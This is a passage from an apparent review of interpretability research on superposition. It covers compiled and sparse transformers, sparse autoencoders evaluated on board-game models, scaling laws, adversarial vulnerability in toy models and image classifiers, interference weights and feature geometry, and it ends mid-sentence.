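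One example program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take, which are finite in number because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then builds each operation from a library of hand-designed parts, such as a neuron layer that works as a lookup table. It arranges these parts in layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on. It also gives each variable its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, and writes out the weights. The network for the "x" program has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds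 the answer.

Researchers can check an interpretability tool's account of a compiled network against the program it was compiled from. But most of the network's weights are zero and it has no superposition, so a tool could succeed here and fail on a network that learned its weights. Lindner and colleagues call these tests a minimum bar.

To make the networks less tidy, they also trained a single matrix to compress the 14 dimensions into fewer. They kept all other weights fixed and trained the matrix so that the compressed network matched the original's activations at every layer as well as its output. Six dimensions were enough to solve the task. In a version with eight, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, and the letters it ignores disappeared. The position codes, only one of which is active at a time, shared overlapping directions. This matches what Elhage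 and colleagues found in their storage networks, though this network computes in several steps.

After compression, a network compiled from another program, one that sorts numbers, no longer worked exactly as that program described. The compiled network gives each target position its own direction, so the first three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seems to have stored the position as a single number instead.

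### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new network by gradient descent, using a loss that forces it to implement a chosen circuit. They assign each step of a known program to an attention head or a layer of neurons, and test the assignment throughout training by swapping activations between inputs.

Suppose a program computes (a + b) × c, and one component of the network should hold a + b. For the input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 9. For a second input, (4, 1, 2), a + b is 5. If the researchers run the network on the first input but copy in that component's activations from the second, the output should become 5 × 3 = 15, and training penalizes any other output.

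This method, interchange intervention training, never swaps the activations of spare attention heads, so a spare head could do part of the computation without training revealing it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of the spare components and penalize any change in the answer. Several spare components still affected the output under the original method, but they had little effect under the stricter one.

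The stricter method still allows a spare component to add a constant. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the spare components' activations with their averages left the output unchanged, but setting them to zero changed it. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though researchers widely regard zeroing activations as an unreliable test.

InterpBench has 86 such networks. Most contain circuits from compiled programs, and one contains a simplified version of a circuit found in the language model GPT-2. On one task, the weights in one layer of the InterpBench network were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled network's weights were. A circuit-finding method also behaved more as it does on ordinary networks.

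Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. An earlier comparison had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep by gradient descent. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. Methods that rely on gradients may have done badly because of how the networks were trained, although one gradient-based method that averages over several points did about as well as ACDC.

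A method that fails on InterpBench may still work on large models, because the small gradients in InterpBench's networks may make them harder for some methods to analyze. Each network also performs only one task and has too few features for a useful test of SAEs.

### Networks that play board games

Board-game models have many more features, and they learn for themselves how to represent the game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two eight-layer transformers that predict the next move in a game, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The input is only a list of moves, but the researcher can work out the board from the rules. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can read the position of the pieces from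 its activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs on each network and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average, over all board properties such as "knight on f3", of the F1 score of the single latent that best detects each property. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Board reconstruction allows several latents to be used together. Using 1,000 games, they first identified the properties that each latent predicts with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any latent identified for that property was active, and computed F1 for the whole board.

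| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The two scores differ because many latents respond to combinations of pieces. A latent that fires only when there is a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 has perfect precision for the knight. But if that combination accounts for 30% of the positions with a knight on f3, the latent's recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.46. A few such latents can together identify nearly every knight on f3, although none of them matches the property individually. An appendix lists lower best scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but with either set of scores, the SAEs miss information that a probe can extract.

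The chess scores leave out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces are still there a few moves into a game, so a latent that merely responds to the beginning of the move list predicts "rook on a1" with high precision. In a control, Karvonen and colleagues tested an SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score was 0.52 with the starting squares included and 0.01 without them, while the linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

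Other properties have the same problem. When the property was whether the player to move still has a queen, the best SAE scored 0.97 for reconstruction on the trained network and 0.95 on the network with random weights. Queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, so the length of the move list largely predicts whether the player still has one. A high score on such a property is weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the network learned.

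Knowing the state of the board doesn't reveal which features the network uses to represent it. Researchers at first found only a nonlinear representation of the board in the Othello network. Later work found a linear one by testing whether a disc belonged to the player to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The chess network also represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", and probes for white and black pieces failed. A low coverage score could therefore mean that the SAE is poor or that the researchers' list contains the wrong features. The scores are more useful for comparing SAEs. For example, dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents scored equally on standard measures, but the larger ones scored higher on coverage and reconstruction, as Karvonen and colleagues had expected.

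### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

For natural language there is no board to consult, but researchers can design the network so that its own parts serve as the reference. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token the network keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The neurons' combined output is therefore

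y = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where the sum runs over the eight active neurons, aᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ is the direction it writes. SAEs assume exactly this form, and here the researcher can read every aᵢ and vᵢ from the network.

The known directions can serve as an answer key only if the neurons represent separate features. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron was active in other passages. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A dense network with the same loss scored 0.605, and a dense network with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. The researchers sampled active passages in proportion to the neuron's activation, so the test gives little weight to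 weak activations, where the neuron could be responding to unrelated meanings.

Small groups of neurons also explain individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone reproduce 95% of that probability, and removing them cuts it to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to reach 95% was 12. But neurons outside the group can sometimes produce the same answer. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough, yet removing them left 90% of the probability.

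Korznikov and colleagues then compared SAEs with transcoders on the middle layer. An SAE reconstructs the layer's output, while a transcoder predicts that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at once, matching the real layer. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

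The SAE's low score is striking because the data meet its assumptions exactly and it has a latent for every neuron. SAEs also fell short under similar conditions on purely synthetic activations, but here the features come from training on text. The transcoder's lead is harder to generalize because the layer it imitates is also wide and sparse. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the lead persisted when they changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. With four active latents, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378. But those variants are still wide and sparse, unlike an ordinary dense layer.

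In a second experiment, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron with about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of its sparse sources' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled sources. This extends the result of the original superposition experiments by showing that compression can produce polysemantic neurons from features that a network learned from text. It doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arise this way, since those models never had a sparse layer to imitate.

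Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that often fire together share more dense neurons. This evidence is weaker because they measured each sparse neuron's link to the dense neurons by averaging the dense neurons' activity over the inputs on which the sparse neuron fires. Two sparse neurons that fire on the same inputs will get the same averages however the dense layer stores them.

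### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections in transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few places, so a researcher can follow its connections. In the Sparse Transformer, by contrast, few neurons are active at once, but each can connect to everything.

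To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss on that task low. They removed a component by fixing its activation at its average value. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with the same overall loss.

One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type. The complete circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. The central components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might have found the circuit without knowing the task.

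Other parts of these networks are harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on text resembling the whole training set rather than on one task. They deleted a weight, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. On new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. With a good rule, this should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo at most 25%.

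About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' network passed the test reliably, as did 10% in a sparse network trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. Sparsity helps a great deal by this measure, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks still lack a short description of when they matter.

### Does a sparse network compute as an ordinary one does?

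A network forced to be sparse might solve its tasks differently from an ordinary network, so even a perfect account of the sparse network could mislead us about ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues don't address this objection directly. The limitations they list concern their network's small size and its simple stories.

Gao and colleagues offer evidence that sparse and dense networks are alike. Their best example is a circuit in a sparse network that detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. A mechanism found in a sparse network thus led to a correct prediction about dense ones,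 though different mechanisms could fail on the same inputs.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse networks together with "bridges", which translate between their activations and those of an existing dense network. In one sparse network, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. But training had pushed these sparse networks to match the dense one, so we can infer little from the result about sparse networks trained on their own. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also note that sparse and dense networks find largely the same tokens hard to predict, but this is weak evidence that the networks work alike, because some tokens are hard for any model.

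Other results favour the objection. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took the trained GPT-2 and trained it further to make its attention sparse. On two tasks, the most important attention patterns before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap was limited. The paper concludes that the sparse models "do not simply preserve a pruned version of the dense circuit". It treats this reorganization as an advantage because the aim is a model that people can understand, but the reorganization is a drawback for researchers who want to learn about the original model.

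A circuit may also misdescribe the sparse network itself. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task that the network had no reason to learn: predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning assembled a circuit that was right over 95% of the time. It used about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he".

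In another test, the right pronoun depended on the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits instead chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which gives the right answer on those examples. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, while the full network was still right 81% of the time. Drori attributes this to the pruning method, not the sparse training. Drori set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits.

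Researchers can test how much a finding depends on sparsity by varying the sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) does this with networks that have about 416 million parameters and predict steps in computer-checked proofs, using three training runs at each of five sparsity levels, from dense to 90% sparse. A claim that holds at every level is unlikely to result from sparsity alone.

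The difference between sparse and ordinary networks may also be smaller for activations than for weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that circuits in ordinary language models already use relatively few neurons, and suggest that changes in transformer design have favoured this. These circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. But the finding suggests that limiting the number of active neurons exaggerates something ordinary models already do, whereas ordinary training does not set 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero.

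## Which predictions about superposition hold in large models

The features of an ordinary large model are unknown, so researchers testing a prediction from the superposition experiments have to choose a stand-in for them: properties that people can label, the latents of an SAE, the tokens a language model can output, or the classes of an image classifier. Many objections to the results concern this choice.

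### More features than dimensions

In the last layer of a language model, the output directions for tokens must overlap if there are more tokens than dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has output directions for more than 128,000 tokens in a space of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to one another. But the superposition prediction also covers the properties that a model represents internally, not just its possible outputs, and it requires that those properties remain distinguishable to the model.

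In a 2023 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues studied how the Pythia language models represent properties of text. They labelled text for more than 100 yes-or-no properties and trained probes to detect each one from only a few neurons. In the middle layers, some single neurons detected French and others detected program code. In the early layers, neurons responded to particular compound words but also to unrelated phrases.

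Several ambiguous neurons can together identify a compound word. Suppose one neuron responds to "hot dog" and "blood type", a second to "hot dog" and "real estate", and a third to "hot dog" and "ice age". Only "hot dog" activates all three, so their sum identifies it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose sum almost perfectly separated one compound word from other combinations of its tokens. They took this as evidence of superposition but didn't try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues add that an apparently single feature for a compound word could be a combination of finer ones.

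Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate the number of features from an SAE. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of "effective features" is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives an estimate of the amount of superposition. In toy models, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with a measure taken from the known feature directions. In Pythia-70M, it was highest in the early layers of neurons, where Gurnee and colleagues had found their compound words. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because their inputs aren't sparse. This fits the toy-model prediction that superposition requires sparsity. However, F depends on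 the SAE, so the estimate is distorted if the SAE splits or merges features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the largest dictionaries, using three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

| Latents in the SAE | Never active in 10 million tokens | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
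| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in images, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Changing a latent's activation changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the latent's meaning. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but language models typically have thousands of dimensions per layer, so 12 million features would mean extensive superposition.

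The number of latents doesn't reliably indicate the number of features, though, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Gemma Scope's developers warn that 30 million latents in their public SAE collection wouldn't establish 30 million features, since many of them probably overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an SAE trained to reconstruct activations had 593 latents clustered around a single direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. Disrupting that direction after the first token of a text barely changed the output, so the 593 latents mostly described variation that the model hardly used. The tests with nearly random dictionaries also showed that readable latents don't prove an SAE has found the model's own features.

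There is strong evidence that large models use overlapping directions, but how many features they store is not well established. To show directly that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an experiment would need more labelled properties than dimensions and a single decoder that reads all of them accurately.

### Loss and width

As language models grow, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition is part of the cause. They trained the storage network of Elhage and colleagues at many widths m, with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. They adjusted the weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay kept superposition low, and a reversed version, which pushes every feature's vector towards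 length 1, made it high.

With little superposition, the network stores only the most common features, so the loss depends on how often the others occur. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for very different frequency patterns, so doubling the width roughly halved it.

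The 1/m comes from the geometry of random directions. If we rotate two random unit vectors in m dimensions so that one lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's m squared coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each averages 1/m. When a feature is active with strength x, the squared false reading on another feature averages x²/m. A typical overlap is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 400, so the squared error is a quarter as large in 400 dimensions.

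For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), so when n is much larger than m, no arrangement can bring it much below 1/m. Training can still give common features smaller overlaps and rare features larger ones. When frequencies fall very steeply, with α above about 1.5, Liu and colleagues observed that the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1), but they haven't solved the model to derive this rule.

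Other toy models give only roughly the same exponent. In the network with 10,000 features described earlier, doubling the width also halved the loss once the network was wide enough. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 in a related model, where doubling the width cuts the loss by 59%.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token as a feature. Its direction was the corresponding row of the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for tokens. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. For the loss, they fitted

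L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of text. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are below 1 by about twice the stated uncertainty, but they clearly favour strong superposition over weak. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, at which a toy network with little superposition would improve very slowly as it widened.

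However, the match doesn't show that interference causes the loss. The result on overlaps is weak evidence, because a matrix of random numbers would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The result on loss is more informative, but wider language models usually have more layers too, which could also lower the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that designers keep depth and width roughly in balance, so the loss due to each should fall at a similar rate, but they don't know how the loss depends on depth. They also cite a theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

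The analysis is also limited because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it treats tokens as features and examines only the language-model head. It therefore doesn't measure interference in the layers that perform most of the model's computation. The researchers suggest varying the width or the feature statistics and testing whether interference predicts the change in loss.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a simpler model that they could solve. It predicts each token from the one before it, using random, fixed token directions. They derived how the loss depends on width, vocabulary size and token frequencies, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. This supports the idea that a narrow representation can produce a scaling law by itself. But the model is far simpler than a transformer,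 and it doesn't learn its token directions.

### Vulnerability to small changes in the input

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. For instance, a classifier may mislabel an altered image that looks the same to a person. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

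Overlap between feature directions lets an attacker combine many tiny effects. Suppose a feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 400 others. Raising each of those 400 features by 0.01 is a change of total length 0.2, but it falsely raises the first feature's reading by 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4. A change of the same length along the first feature's own direction would raise its reading by only 0.2.

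Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features sparser, superposition and vulnerability both increased, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine. Next they used adversarial training, a defence that trains networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension.

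Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparser networks look more robust, not less. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters as well as the number.

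Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could calculate the right answer even after an attack. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the inputs to m dimensions and then computes a score for every class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer.

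To move the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change δ in the input raises it by (w_t − w_s)·Eδ, where E is the compressing matrix and the w's are the directions that read out the classes. For a given length, the best change is therefore

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, E and the readout use nearly the same direction for each class, so an attack from class s to class t changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). For example, let class 1 have the direction (1, 0) and class 2 the direction (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3, because 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 1 = 0. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the result is −1.41, so the attack sharply lowers that evidence. Both networks represent three classes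 in two dimensions, but they have different vulnerabilities.

Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. This match alone is weak evidence about superposition, because the search follows the gradient and the prediction formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network. The controls are more convincing. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also give an attacker more wrong answers to target, but that can't be the main reason, because accuracy was much higher for ten classes in five dimensions (87.2%) than for six classes in two (31.0%).

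This account also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their feature directions differently when the features were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When neighbouring classes occurred together in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

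Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the output. They used the directions that read out the classes as stand-ins for features. They measured how much each attack raised or lowered the score of each uninvolved class and compared this with the overlaps between directions. For example, an attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

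| Dimensions | Correlation with overlaps | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations match the prediction, but they mostly concern the side effects of an attack. Once an attack moves the activations from one class direction towards another, the overlaps determine what happens to the other scores. The last column is more important for judging whether overlap makes the network vulnerable in the first place. With ten dimensions, the classes hardly interfered, yet the network was about as easy to fool as with two. Under attack, it still classified 15% of the images it normally got right, compared with 20% with two dimensions.

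Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out another explanation, that narrow networks are more fragile because they are less capable. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with normal accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. But the figures also show that interference between classes in the last layer isn't the main weakness of these networks, though interference between unknown features in earlier layers could still be. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

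Gorton and Lewis considered the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained SAEs on the networks' activations. At the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They had no other explanation for the improvement, but the more robust networks' activations might vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

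A strong adversarial attack also raised the number of active sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18 from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. An SAE trained on normal images might also activate more latents on any unfamiliar input, although a weaker attack raised the number by only 2%.

Bereska and colleagues got a different result with their count of effective features. In networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased both the number of features and the networks' robustness. For harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced the number of features. The ResNet18 result could fit the second pattern, because sorting ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes is hard. But if both measurements are right, networks can become more robust without reducing superposition, so robustness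 also depends on something else. None of these researchers attacked a language model.

### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. In the storage network, the matrix U = WᵀW contains the effective weight from every feature to every output. The task is to copy each feature, so a network with 100 features needs only the 100 weights on the diagonal. If the network stores those features in 20 dimensions, their directions overlap, so many of the other 9,900 weights aren't zero. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these extra weights interference weights.

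Weights that exist only because directions overlap can mislead anyone who tries to understand a model from its weights. In a language model, a researcher can calculate the weight with which an SAE latent for Hebrew text raises or lowers each token's logit. Some of these weights exist because Hebrew letters tend to follow Hebrew text, while others may exist only because of overlap. A researcher who treats the second kind as meaningful will look for a purpose they don't have.

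In the toy model, Olah and colleagues could identify a useful weight by removing it and checking whether the loss rose. A histogram of all the weights showed many interference weights around zero and a few large, useful ones. They also trained a second network from a different random start and plotted its weights against the first network's. The useful weights were large in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated across the two.

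An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model had produced plots with the same general shape, both in the histogram for the Hebrew latent and in a comparison between two separately trained models. But Olah and colleagues compared the plots only by eye, and they had stopped training the toy network early because this made it resemble the language model more closely. The histograms also weren't quite equivalent, since the toy one marks weights by their effect on the loss, whereas the language-model one marks tokens by whether they fit the researchers' interpretation of the latent.

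The simple toy model doesn't reproduce the hardest part of the problem, which is that useful weights and apparent interference weights can overlap in size. They did so for a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, so a researcher couldn't just discard the small weights. Olah and colleagues then designed a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions that has to compute combinations of the features instead of copying them. It showed the same overlap, but only with carefully chosen settings and before training had finished. They ask readers to treat all these results with low confidence.

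Correlated features make it even harder to identify useful weights by size. In another toy network, the features came in two sets that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were large and negative. These weights can be large without being useful because the features they connect are never active together, so the weights do no harm in training.

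A direct test in a large model would be to remove individual weights and measure the effect on the loss. A dictionary with 10 million latents has 100 trillion pairs of latents, too many to test in full. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a small sample and using the results to check methods that need less compute.

### From polygons to clusters and rings

Elhage and colleagues were least confident that the regular shapes would carry over to large models. Even in toy models, the shapes depend on the data. Olah and colleagues found the familiar pentagons when the features were independent and each was active in a quarter of the samples. When each feature was active in only one sample in 1,000, they found no clean shapes, although the overlaps between features seemed to have an upper limit.

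Correlations between features change the arrangement more fundamentally. In the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, related words helped to reconstruct one another, and the networks formed clusters and rings that resemble structures in language models. But overlap isn't always best for features that occur together. When Stevinson and colleagues made pairs of classes often appear together in their own toy task, the network put the two classes in each pair at right angles, because they had to compete for the answer.

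An experiment with neighbouring classes shows how a ring can form. Each sample had a random position on a circle, and classes near that position were more likely to be active. With six classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions had an average correlation of 0.92 across networks trained from different random starts, compared with 0.18 for independent features. The classes always formed a ring in the same order, although a single direction still represented each class.

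In the image classifiers, the arrangement also reflected the data. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, were closer together, and the pattern was similar across random starts. But when the researchers started from a network already trained on 14 million images, the classes ended up about equally spaced and in a different order each time. This network made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that the earlier pattern came from the classes the networks confused with one another. An even arrangement can therefore reappear on natural images when a network no longer confuses the classes.

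Language models have rings too. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found circles for days of the week, months and years in two-dimensional parts of a model's activations. When they swapped in the same part from another input, the model's answers changed on two kinds of question, which shows that the model uses the circle. Other quantities lie on curves, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in a counting task, which SAE latents cut into separate pieces.

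Researchers disagree about whether a circle of months is one feature that needs two dimensions or twelve overlapping features, arranged in a ring because neighbouring months occur in similar contexts. The toy experiment with neighbouring classes shows that the second explanation is possible, but not that it is true of language models. The answer affects any count of features, since the same two dimensions would hold either one feature or twelve.

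Nobody can yet check whether features in a large model take up exact fractions of a dimension, such as 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair. The formula for a feature's dimensionality includes its overlap with every other feature, so calculating it requires a complete list of the model's feature directions.

### The predictions compared

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, would use less superposition. They reasoned that if inactive neurons require no computation, a model could give features their own neurons with little extra computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The closest work they cite split the neurons of ordinary networks into a larger number of sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy improved and the neurons became less polysemantic,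 but splitting the neurons at random produced much of the same improvement.

| Prediction | Stand-in for the features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directions overlap | Output tokens | Supported: the output layer has more directions than dimensions |
| Models store more features than they have dimensions | Labelled properties, SAE latents | Partly supported: good examples, but no reliable count |
| Loss falls as 1/m | Output tokens | Partly supported: the exponent is 0.91, but other causes could produce it |
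| Superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack | Image classes, SAE latents | Partly supported: true in toy models, with indirect and conflicting evidence from image classifiers |
| Overlap creates useless weights between features | SAE latents and output tokens | Partly supported: similar plots from a one-layer language model |
| Features form regular polygons | Wikipedia words, days and months | Altered by realistic data: clusters, rings and curves |
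| Features take up simple fractions of a dimension | None available | Untested |
| Mixture-of-experts models use less superposition | None so far | Untested |

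## How to test whether a toy result carries over

Several of the superposition predictions have only partial support, either because something else could have caused the same result or nobody could measure what the toy model predicted. A better-planned test has five steps. The researcher states the prediction in measurable terms, checks the assumptions behind it, makes the toy model more realistic one property at a time, uses a control to test a rival explanation, and intervenes in the real model.

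A proposal for improving transformers shows what each step can catch. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, even when a token just needs something from the word before it. A Canon layer provides a cheaper route by adding to each token's vector hₜ a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

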